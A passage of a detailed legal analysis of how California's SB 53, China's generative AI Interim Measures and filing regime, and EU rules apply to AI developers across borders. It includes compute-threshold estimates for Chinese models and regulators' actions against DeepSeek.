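California's law lacks this clarity. A developer in another state has to predict how a court would apply the presumption, and it could plausibly conclude that the law doesn't apply to it and publish nothing. The Attorney General would then have to argue that the law does apply before reaching the substance of the case, possibly for a penalty of no more than $1 million.

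Because SB 53 is silent on this point, a court can read it as limited to conduct connected with California and leave the whole text in place. The court that reviewed the art royalty law had no narrower reading available, because that law expressly covered sales outside California, so it struck out those words. If applying SB 53 to one developer were unconstitutional, its severability clause would preserve the other applications. California also avoids arguments over what "deployed in California" means, and it can still claim authority over Californian companies that release their models only elsewhere.

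For now the choice affects few companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. It would matter more if one of them moved, or if more developers in other states crossed the compute threshold. The Department of Technology could recommend a territorial condition in its yearly review.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that is consistent with the law's purposes.

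In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Since *Ross*, that argument would be difficult to win against SB 53 as it applies to companies with Californian users, but it would be more promising in a case about a developer with no users there.

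An executive order can't repeal a state law. Trump's order also called for a proposed federal statute to override state AI laws, which would have been unnecessary if existing federal law already did so. California was still treating SB 53 as in force in November 2026, when Newsom released his proposals to strengthen the state's rules.

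## Whom do China's generative AI rules cover, at home and abroad?

The Interim Measures cover any company, Chinese or foreign, that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They apply to Baidu's chatbot, and would apply to ChatGPT if OpenAI made it available to people in Shanghai. They don't apply to a Chinese company's chatbot that only people abroad can use, although several other Chinese laws do. Company size and training compute make no difference. Most of the hard cases depend on the meaning of "public", which the Measures don't define.

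### The wording of Article 2

Article 2 of China's generative AI Measures, which the central government enacted in July 2023, says they apply when generative AI is used to provide services "to the public" in mainland China. If other state rules govern the use of these services for news, publishing, film or artistic creation, those rules apply. The article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

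The exclusion ended an argument about the April 2023 draft. In a widely circulated English translation, that draft covered the research and development of generative AI products as well as public services. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, thought the translation misleading and read the draft as covering research and development only for products offered to the public. The final text matches their reading. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese law firm, summarised its scope as services to the domestic public, excluding research and internal applications.

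Coverage depends on where people are, not on their nationality. The mainland public includes a Canadian engineer living in Shenzhen but not a Chinese student in Toronto. The Measures therefore cover a chatbot that a company in Shanghai offers only to the city's foreign residents.

It is less clear what a foreign company must do to "provide" a service in China. Sun and Zeng read the draft as reaching any service that the mainland public can access, wherever it comes from. But some people in China use ChatGPT through a VPN, against OpenAI's terms, and it would be odd to say that OpenAI provides them with a service. The Measures contain nothing like the EU's test of whether a seller targets buyers in a territory. A laboratory that refuses mainland accounts and phone numbers has a good argument that the Measures don't cover it, even if some users get around the block.

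### Do business customers count as the public?

Sun and Zeng listed several cases that the draft left unresolved, including a service licensed to one private company for in-house use, a service open only to certain public institutes, and an open-source model that anyone can download. The final text doesn't expressly settle any of them.

The argument for counting business customers as part of the public rests on Article 22. It defines providers to include those who offer generative AI "through programmable interfaces", and API customers are very often companies. It also defines users as organisations and individuals. If only consumers counted as the public, a developer could sell API access to every company in China without being a provider, and the reference to interfaces would have little effect.

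The opposing argument is that a company buying a model for its own staff resembles those that Article 2 excludes, which use the technology without offering it to anyone. The Measures are also aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion, and a contract-review tool for forty lawyers has little such influence. As Sun and Zeng point out, China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic content apply whoever the recipient is, so the drafters presumably added "the public" to the Interim Measures to narrow their scope.

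Both arguments have some force, and the answer probably depends on who may sign up for the service and who sees its output.

| Arrangement | Probably within the Measures? |
|---|---|
| A developer sells API access to any company that registers | Yes |
| A bank puts a chatbot for its customers into its app | Yes, the bank is a provider |
| A bank runs a question-answering tool for its own staff | No |
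| A developer builds that tool for the bank and for nobody else | Doubtful |
| A developer publishes model weights and offers no service | Doubtful |
| Another company runs those weights as a public chatbot | Yes, that company is a provider |

The answers for the bank follow Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a practical guide to filing. The guide treats a closed internal tool as outside the Measures in principle. But a company may become a provider if it builds generative functions into its own app, website or subscription software and offers them directly to users. Subscription software is often sold to businesses, so on this view selling only to businesses does not guarantee that a company falls outside the Measures.

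The filing system gives developers a reason to file even if they doubt the law requires it. A bank that wants a customer chatbot will prefer a filed model, because the bank's app then qualifies for the lighter registration, and a developer that hasn't filed will lose the sale.

In October 2024, Microsoft barred individuals in China from using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service but let enterprise customers continue. That fits the narrower reading of "the public", but it is weak evidence of how the regulator reads the term. A developer that sells only to businesses may still have to file its algorithm under the 2023 rules on synthetic content, which cover suppliers of the technology.

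### Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan

The Chinese text refers to the public *jingnei*, "within the territory" of the People's Republic, and the English translation adds "mainland" in brackets. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) also describes the scope as "the public of mainland China". This is the usual meaning of *jingnei*, as Chinese law on border crossings and data transfers treats Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as outside the territory in this sense, although Beijing claims sovereignty over all three.

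The Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macao, their constitutional documents, also keep the Interim Measures from applying there. Under Article 18 of each, national laws apply in the region only if an annex lists them, and neither annex lists the Measures. Taiwan has its own government, and Beijing's regulators have no power there.

A Hong Kong company can therefore run a chatbot for Hong Kong users without filing it on the mainland. If it opens the chatbot to people in Shenzhen, the chatbot becomes a service offered from outside the mainland, which the mainland authorities can block. The rules treat a mainland developer that offers a service only in Hong Kong the same as one that offers it only in Brazil.

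The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic draw the boundary differently. They serve Taiwan but leave mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao off their lists of supported places.

### Filing

For most developers, the first real contact with the regulator is the algorithm filing under Article 17. The article requires this filing and a security assessment only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. That test comes from 2018 rules covering forums, blogs, chat groups, short-video services and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to act.

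The April 2023 draft would have required the assessment for every generative service. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting it to services with these properties, and the final Article 17 does so. Press reports often omit this limit and say that every public model needs approval. The regulator's notice keeps the limit, but the provider of a general chatbot used by millions can hardly argue that the chatbot has no capacity to influence opinion. The provider of a narrow tool, such as one that removes backgrounds from photographs, could make that argument more plausibly.

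The regulator introduced the separate filing for generative services, often called the large-model filing, while carrying out the Measures. Article 17 does not mention it by name. A developer applies to the cyberspace office of its province, and the national office completes the filing. The process includes testing. Under a technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, developers were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and show that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. Companies building on someone else's foundation model were to use a model that had completed the filing, which would rule out most foreign models.

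The official total has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Mondaq gives those for April. 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the August figures, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
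|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Developers completed 446 filings in 2025, about 37 a month, and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Enforcement probably explains part of the increase. In April 2026 the regulator began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications, and the first stage partly targeted services that had not filed or registered as required. According to Mondaq, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in that stage, though the figure includes other kinds of violation.

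An app that uses a filed or registered service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The notices and numbers make coverage easier to check than in California, where no public list exists. The Measures may still cover a developer missing from the Chinese list, which may be absent because it has no public service or because it is breaking the rules.

### Foreign models on the list

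The list includes services from at least two foreign companies, Apple and Samsung. It does not include ChatGPT or Claude, which are not available in China.

On 15 July 2026 the regulator announced seven filings for AI services that run on phones. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reported that Apple's Shanghai company had completed the filing for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on 8 July. Samsung's service was among the seven, as were those of Chinese phone makers such as Huawei, Oppo and Xiaomi. The newspaper also says that the Interim Measures took effect on 15 July, but it seems to have confused them with the rules on human-like interaction, which did take effect that day.

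Each entry on the list names the service and the company that filed it, which may not be the company that trained the model. In July, Hindustan Times' *Alibaba Qwen and Baidu* described Alibaba's Qwen as the main engine of Apple's Chinese service. In August, Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support (carried by The Indian Express as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*). Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and neither company responded to its questions. If they are right, Apple would be the first foreign company with approval to offer a proprietary model in China, which implies that Samsung's filed service does not count as a proprietary model.

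Evidence from Apple's phones fits both accounts. On 29 September, Apple's mainland certificates for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models gained three filing numbers, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The numbers are for Apple Intelligence, Alibaba's Qwen and Alibaba's image generator, Wanxiang. Apple's number contains the digits 20250616. If these are a date, they may show when Apple applied, and the process would then have taken more than a year.

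In November, Shanghai's regulator announced that Apple had also registered the service for tablets and laptops, as *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reported. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that the public release was scheduled for later that month.

Most foreign companies avoid the problem by using a Chinese model in the products they sell in China. Samsung used Baidu's model in its Galaxy S24 phones in 2024. BMW has chosen Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models for its Chinese cars, and Tesla has used DeepSeek's and ByteDance's. Using a filed Chinese model spares a company the national filing. But nothing in the Interim Measures requires a Chinese partner, so Hindustan Times goes too far in saying that China's data rules oblige foreign firms to enter such partnerships.

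### Blocking and investment rules

Under Article 20, the basis for blocking foreign services, the national internet regulator calls in other agencies only against a service that does not meet Chinese requirements. In theory OpenAI could comply and stay, but it would have to accept the content rules and file through a local cyberspace office, and it has no Chinese establishment from which to file.

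The authorities were blocking foreign chatbots before the Measures existed, and Article 20 gave that practice a specific legal basis. According to Sun and Zeng, most mainland users could not reach these chatbots even before the April 2023 draft, because either the providers (for example, by requiring a foreign phone number) or the Chinese government restricted access. Article 20 is most useful against small foreign services that would otherwise go unnoticed. A Chinese reseller of a foreign model is still subject to the ordinary penalties, because the reseller is itself a provider in China.

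Under Article 23, a foreign company that sets up in China to offer its own chatbot must obtain any permit that other laws require and comply with the rules on foreign investment. Those rules have generally capped foreign ownership at 50% for value-added telecommunications businesses, which include many online information services. Since 2024 a pilot scheme has lifted the cap for some services in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. Foreign investors may not run internet news, online publishing or audiovisual services. A paid chatbot that summarises the day's news could fall close to several of these categories.

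### The American bans

Even if China lifted all its blocks, the leading American laboratories would still refuse most Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported places such as China. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't buy access to Claude, although the Interim Measures would not cover its use there.

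The Measures only partly explain the absence of American chatbots from China. The Chinese and American sides each block access, so removing one block would leave the other. The laboratories are giving up a large market. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to an official report cited by ABC Color.

Contract terms are less effective for open weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under a permissive licence, and a company in Hangzhou can download it. If the company offers the model to the mainland public from its own servers, the company is the provider and must complete the filing. OpenAI has no obvious duty under the Measures, because it provides no service in China.

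### Chinese services for users abroad

By the wording of Article 2, the Interim Measures do not cover a Chinese developer that offers a chatbot or an API only outside the mainland, so it needs no filing for that service. Some developers offer separate products in China and abroad. ByteDance runs Doubao in China and has offered another chatbot, Cici, abroad. MiniMax offers the companion app Xingye in China and Talkie in other countries.

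If a developer offers a single service worldwide, the Measures cover it because it has mainland users, but they give its foreign users no rights. The developer's duties to the Chinese regulator may affect those users only indirectly. Training a model to follow China's content rules is often the easiest way to comply. Users who download DeepSeek's models abroad have found that the models avoid some subjects that are sensitive in China, although the Measures don't require this outside the mainland.

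Other Chinese laws apply because the company, its servers or its staff are in China. Take a developer in Hangzhou that sells an API only to Brazilians and runs the model on its own servers in China:

- The Cybersecurity Law covers anyone who builds or operates a network on the mainland, so it covers the servers. The location of the customers is irrelevant.
- The Personal Information Protection Law covers the handling of personal data in China, including data about foreigners.
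- The 2023 rules on synthetic content cover the use of the technology on the mainland to provide internet information services. They have no condition about the public, so they arguably cover this API too. The authorities do not seem to have said whether they read the rules this way.

Under China's data-export provisions of March 2024, a company that collects personal data abroad, processes it in China and sends the result back needs no export assessment, provided it adds no personal data from China and no "important data" (a legal category for data that could affect national security or the economy). The developer can therefore process the Brazilian user's question in Hangzhou and send back the answer without an assessment. The exemption would not cover sending its domestic users' chat records to a training centre in Singapore. Exporting the ordinary personal data of more than a million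 people in a year requires a security assessment by the regulator, and the threshold for sensitive data is 10,000 people.

Chinese law can also limit what the developer tells foreign authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires organisations in China to get official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office would count as such a body, and a Chinese company that received its information requests would have had to consider this.

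Export controls matter more when the technology itself leaves the country. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, during the first American attempt to force a sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added recommendation technology and several AI techniques, such as speech recognition and interactive understanding. Those entries predate ChatGPT and do not mention model weights. Selling answers through an API probably doesn't export the technology behind them, but moving the research team and its unpublished methods abroad might. Publishing model weights is harder to classify, since it gives away the model. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published weights for years, which suggests the authorities have at least tolerated the practice.

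China can still exert some control over an AI company that has left the country, as it did with Manus. The Chinese founders of Manus, an AI agent, moved their business to Singapore in 2025 and closed the product to mainland users. The Interim Measures gave the authorities no power over it. But after Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine the sale under the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. In April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase under the foreign-investment security review and told the parties to undo it.

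### Later rules, and the missing frontier test

Chinese authorities have added several sets of rules since 2023. Each has its own scope clause, so one set can cover a developer that another does not.

| Rules | In force since | Whom they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Those who use the technology on the mainland to provide internet information services |
| Synthetic content | January 2023 | The same, plus suppliers of the technology |
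| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Those who offer generative AI to the mainland public |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | Online service providers that fall under any of the three sets above |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | In the draft, those who offer emotionally interactive AI to the mainland public |

The labelling rules take their scope from the older rules, so they can cover a service that the Interim Measures leave out. A company that sells a voice-cloning tool to a single film studio may not count as serving the public under the Interim Measures, but it may still have to label the output because it falls under the 2023 rules on synthetic content.

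The rules on human-like interaction cover companion chatbots and similar products. The regulator's December 2025 draft used the same phrase about the public as the Interim Measures, so it left open the question of business customers. Under the draft, a provider would also need a security assessment on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds count users, whereas those in the EU and California count computing operations. The Cyberspace Administration of China included one human-like service among the 133 filings of September and October.

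No binding Chinese instrument up to early December 2026 appears to single out frontier models. The closest is the amended Cybersecurity Law, a national statute adopted in October 2025. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* says the law's new AI clause supports developing the technology and stresses ethics and risk monitoring. The clause doesn't define a class of advanced models or give their developers specific duties.

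A governance framework that the national standards committee published in September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, a danger that Western frontier rules also address. Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework. The committee's emergency response guide, from the same month, ranks incidents by the people affected, business losses and harm to society. A chatbot of any size could cause a high-ranking incident by repeatedly producing politically forbidden content.

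In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other bodies published draft ethics rules that would reach closer to the research stage. Outside experts would have to review work on certain listed subjects, including systems that merge humans with machines, guide public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. The list, which officials can change, is based on what a system does, so it could cover a small laboratory working on autonomous systems but not the developer of an enormous general model.

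A general AI law might introduce a frontier category. In March 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars published an unofficial proposal that would have put extra duties on "critical" AI, including foundation models above certain levels of computing power, parameters or use. It did not specify those levels. The government listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no official draft has followed.

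## Which foreign rules do Chinese developers face?

Chinese developers that offer models in Europe have the same duties under the AI Act as American ones. By outside estimates, ByteDance and Zhipu have trained models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and Moonshot probably has too. California's SB 53 probably covers none of the nine leading Chinese developers yet, but ByteDance may already be training a model large enough to bring it under the law. It is less certain that either law can change what these companies do. The best evidence comes from the actions that data-protection and consumer authorities have taken against DeepSeek since January 2025.

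### How the models reach Europe and California

| Developer | Main routes to users | Business in the EU or California |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen chat site and app, Alibaba Cloud API, weights, Amazon's Bedrock | Data centres in Frankfurt and Silicon Valley; the AliExpress shop |
| ByteDance | BytePlus API, AI tools in the video editor CapCut, some weights | TikTok's Irish company; offices in San Jose |
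| DeepSeek | Chat site and app, API, weights, Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure | None known |
| Moonshot | Kimi chat site and app, API, weights, Bedrock | None known |
| Zhipu | Z.ai chat site, API, weights, Bedrock | None known |
| MiniMax | Hailuo (video) and Talkie (companion) apps, API, weights, Bedrock | None known |
| Tencent | Tencent Cloud API, weights (some licences exclude the EU) | The games companies Supercell in Helsinki and Riot Games in Los Angeles |
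| Baidu | Weights, Ernie site | Research office in Sunnyvale |
| Xiaomi | Weights, API | Phone sales companies across Europe |

A Chinese model can reach users in Europe or California who have no dealings with its developer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the company's largest open-weight model, advertises a chat site and an API. A copy of the description on a Hugging Face page for Dell customers names the Dell server that can run the model. A company in Munich could run K3 on that server without contacting Moonshot.

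Moonshot also has users in California. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes coding software, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, that DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and that Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. All three are San Francisco companies. They may not pay Moonshot, since each could run the weights itself or rent them from an American host. Individuals can buy access directly from Moonshot. In October, Willison (2026), a programmer in California, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API.

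In Europe, Moonshot can become a provider indirectly, through another company's product. If an American app containing an unmodified Kimi model goes on sale in Spain, Moonshot probably has duties for that model, even if it has never sold anything to anyone in Spain. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) confirms an exception for developers that have explicitly excluded use in the EU.

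None of the nine developers seems to have publicly named a representative under the AI Act or published a training-data summary in the Commission's format. A representative appointed under EU data-protection law wouldn't count unless it also held a mandate under the AI Act. A developer may have appointed a representative without announcing it, because the Act doesn't require an announcement. The missing summaries are better evidence of a breach because providers must publish them, but models released before August 2025 don't need one until August 2027.

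### Applying the thresholds

The revenue column includes affiliates and is for 2025 or the nearest financial year. Revenue has no bearing on whether the AI Act applies.

| Developer | Best evidence on training compute | Above 10^25 (EU systemic risk)? | Above 10^26 (SB 53)? | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B: 7.9 × 10^24; Qwen3.8-Max unpublished | Probably | Unknown, probably not | Over $130 billion |
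| ByteDance | Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Perhaps, for a model in training | Estimated above $150 billion |
| DeepSeek | R1: 4 × 10^24; V4 Pro unpublished | Cannot be judged | Very probably not | Unknown; an affiliate may exceed $500 million |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: 3 × 10^24; Kimi K3: about 10^25 | Probably | No | Estimated below $500 million |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25; GLM-5: 7 × 10^24 | Yes, for older models | Very probably not | About $100 million |
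| MiniMax | M2: far below 10^25 | Probably not | Very probably not | $79 million |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-Large: 2 × 10^24 | Cannot be judged for newer models | No sign of it | Over $100 billion |
| Baidu | No usable figure | Cannot be judged | No sign of it | About $18 billion |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash: well below 10^25 | Cannot be judged for newer models | No sign of it | Over $60 billion |

The figures for Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. In mid-2025 it counted 33 models worldwide trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Four were Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

 

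None of the four Chinese models came near 10^26. Epoch also named 22 models, including ByteDance's video generator Seedance, that it thought were below 10^25, though it could not rule out that they exceeded it.

Epoch calculated the Doubao-pro figure from the model's size and training data. Its figure for GLM-4-Plus is less reliable because Epoch inferred it from test scores, as it does when developers publish too little. When Epoch checked this method against models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. It also overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute more than fourfold. The method will tend to overestimate compute for any company that gets unusually good results from little of it.

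For open-weight models, it is often better to calculate training compute directly, at six operations per active parameter per token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. That gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on only as much text as K2, the main run took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. More than about 3% of extra text would have put it over. The EU also counts later training, and K3 had a lot of it. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Substack, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" versions of the model for different kinds of task, combined them into one, and created 51.2 million simulated computers for training and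 testing. K3 is therefore probably above the EU threshold. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, Moonshot would have needed some 160 trillion tokens, ten times K2's total.

The same commentary gives DeepSeek's V4 Pro 49 billion active parameters. Its training would pass 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens, a little over twice what DeepSeek used for V3, so the model could be on either side of that threshold. MiniMax's M2, from October 2025, has 10 billion active parameters and would have needed 167 trillion tokens to reach it.

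Zhipu's newer models may take less compute to train than its older ones. For GLM-5, released in February 2026, it reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations, excluding later training. Its systemic-risk duties may therefore depend on whether it offers, or ever offered, the GLM-4 models in Europe.

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. If the same share of its parameters is active as in K3, and Alibaba trained it on the 36 trillion tokens it reported for an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, its training compute is about 2 × 10^25 operations. Both assumptions could be wrong, so "probably" in the table is a guess based on this estimate.

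### Is any Chinese model above 10^26?

No credible public estimate seems to put a finished Chinese model above 10^26 training operations. The model most likely to exceed that is a 10-trillion-parameter model that ByteDance is reportedly still training. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance wants it to rival Anthropic's Mythos (*ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*), but Park (2026) calls the training run unconfirmed in *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses*.

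Nobody has published a compute figure for ByteDance's model. If its proportion of active parameters matched K3's, it would have about 375 billion active parameters, and its training would pass 10^26 operations after about 44 trillion tokens. Developers already train on roughly that much data. ByteDance may therefore already be a frontier developer under SB 53, which also covers training runs that have only begun, and its revenue would make it a large frontier developer. If ByteDance offered the model only in China, California would have a weak territorial basis for applying the law, even though the company has offices in San Jose.

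The smaller companies are unlikely to follow soon. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million in rented chips, nearly twice MiniMax's 2025 revenue. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that her company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune. But the cost per operation is falling, and Epoch AI has projected that about 30 models worldwide will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027.

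Some Chinese developers would meet SB 53's revenue test more easily than their own sales suggest, because the test includes the revenue of affiliates, such as companies under common control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose 2025 revenue one press estimate put above $700 million. If that is right, DeepSeek would become a large frontier developer with its first sufficiently large model, even if it gave the model away. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot in 2024, but Alibaba's revenue would count toward Moonshot's total only if the stake gave it control.

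### Capability without the compute

A compute threshold is a poor way for the EU to identify powerful Chinese models, because Chinese developers have specialised in getting strong results with less compute. Moonshot claims that K3's design gives about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. Developers can also save compute by training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch suggests MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way.

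Generating such answers adds few operations to the total, even if the Commission counts them. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a model with a trillion active parameters, which is a generous assumption, 100 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU's threshold.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Moonshot would find it awkward to argue that K3 falls short of this standard, because K3's model card advertises "frontier intelligence". By Moonshot's own measurements, K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on a graduate-level science test (93.5 against 92.6) but much lower on the harder Humanity's Last Exam (43.5 against 53.3). Moonshot would presumably stress the Humanity's Last Exam result if it were trying to avoid designation.

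Licences also affect developers' obligations for smaller models. Park describes Chinese developers releasing small models under the permissive MIT licence and large ones under licences that require bigger businesses to pay. A licence requiring payment would rule out the AI Act's open-source exception, even for a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Italy, South Korea and Germany against DeepSeek

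The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after the company released R1. It asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek's privacy policy already stated that users' information was stored on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China". The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January.

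On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. According to the authority, the companies behind the app had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the Union that offer services to people in it, even for free. People in Italy could reportedly still open DeepSeek's website after the order, so the measure worked mainly through the app stores.

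In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek appointed a local agent in February 2025, admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads at the regulator's request. The regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or withdraw its app from the German stores. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies had to assess her notice but didn't have to agree with it, and neither seems to have removed the app. Kamp's decision to go to Apple and Google suggests that she expected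 more from companies with large European businesses than from DeepSeek, which has none.

Italy's competition authority opened its own case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. A year earlier, the company had denied that European law applied to it. However, improving the warnings was much easier than keeping European data out of China, which would have meant rebuilding the service.

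ByteDance's experience shows that having a local company makes foreign rules harder to avoid. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined ByteDance's TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok appealed. It had to, because with an Irish subsidiary and many millions of European users it could not plausibly say that it had no business in Europe.

### What the listed companies disclose

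Zhipu and MiniMax are the easiest of the start-ups to assess because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI used their published accounts to estimate what each spends on computing.

MiniMax has more to lose abroad. It earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China, largely from consumer apps. The AI Act's €15 million maximum fine for smaller companies would be over a fifth of its revenue for the year. MiniMax has also disclosed that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it for copyright infringement in a federal court in Los Angeles in September 2025, over characters that its video generator reproduces. The studios sued before any Californian official did, and under federal copyright law, which has no compute threshold.

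Overseas sales made up roughly a tenth of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 and came mostly from Southeast Asia, so losing the European market would hurt it little at present. The foreign measure that matters most to Zhipu is the US Entity List, to which the Commerce Department added it in January 2025. The listing bars suppliers from sending Zhipu American technology without a licence. Because it binds the suppliers, it works without Zhipu's cooperation. Zhipu had to explain the listing to investors.

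### Would an order have any effect?

If a developer has no assets in Europe, the AI Office would have to act through third parties, which differ in what they can stop.

| Pressure point | Most exposed | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Fine collected from local assets | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi | Developers with nothing in Europe |
| Removal from app stores | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot | Websites, APIs and weights |
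| Paying customers leave | MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba | Free users |
| American cloud hosts drop the model | All open-weight developers | Copies on customers' own machines |
| Removal from Hugging Face | All open-weight developers | Mirrors and earlier downloads |

The Act's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the model's provider. Hosts such as Apple, Amazon and Hugging Face might comply voluntarily, as the app stores may have done in Italy, and they have their own reasons to avoid a dispute with the Commission. But a developer loses little when a host drops its model if the host was paying it nothing. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who argues that releasing weights lets a company such as Moonshot spread its influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. Releasing weights also protects the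 company from regulators, because other companies' servers keep running the model whatever happens to Moonshot's.

California has fewer options. It could seek at most $1 million from ByteDance for one violation of SB 53, an amount ByteDance earns in a few minutes. If Tencent ever trained a model above the threshold, its ownership of Riot Games would give the state an asset to collect from.

### Covered only on paper?

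One reason to think the EU may struggle to enforce its rules against Chinese developers is the case of Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the internet. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview had no European office, denied that EU law applied to it, and seems to have paid little or nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu could do the same. Chinese courts are unlikely to collect a European fine, and China's Data Security Law gives a company a reason to refuse to hand over documents. No Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice. The AI Office has sent some of them requests for information, which Rhein-Zeitung describes as binding, but nothing public shows how they have answered.

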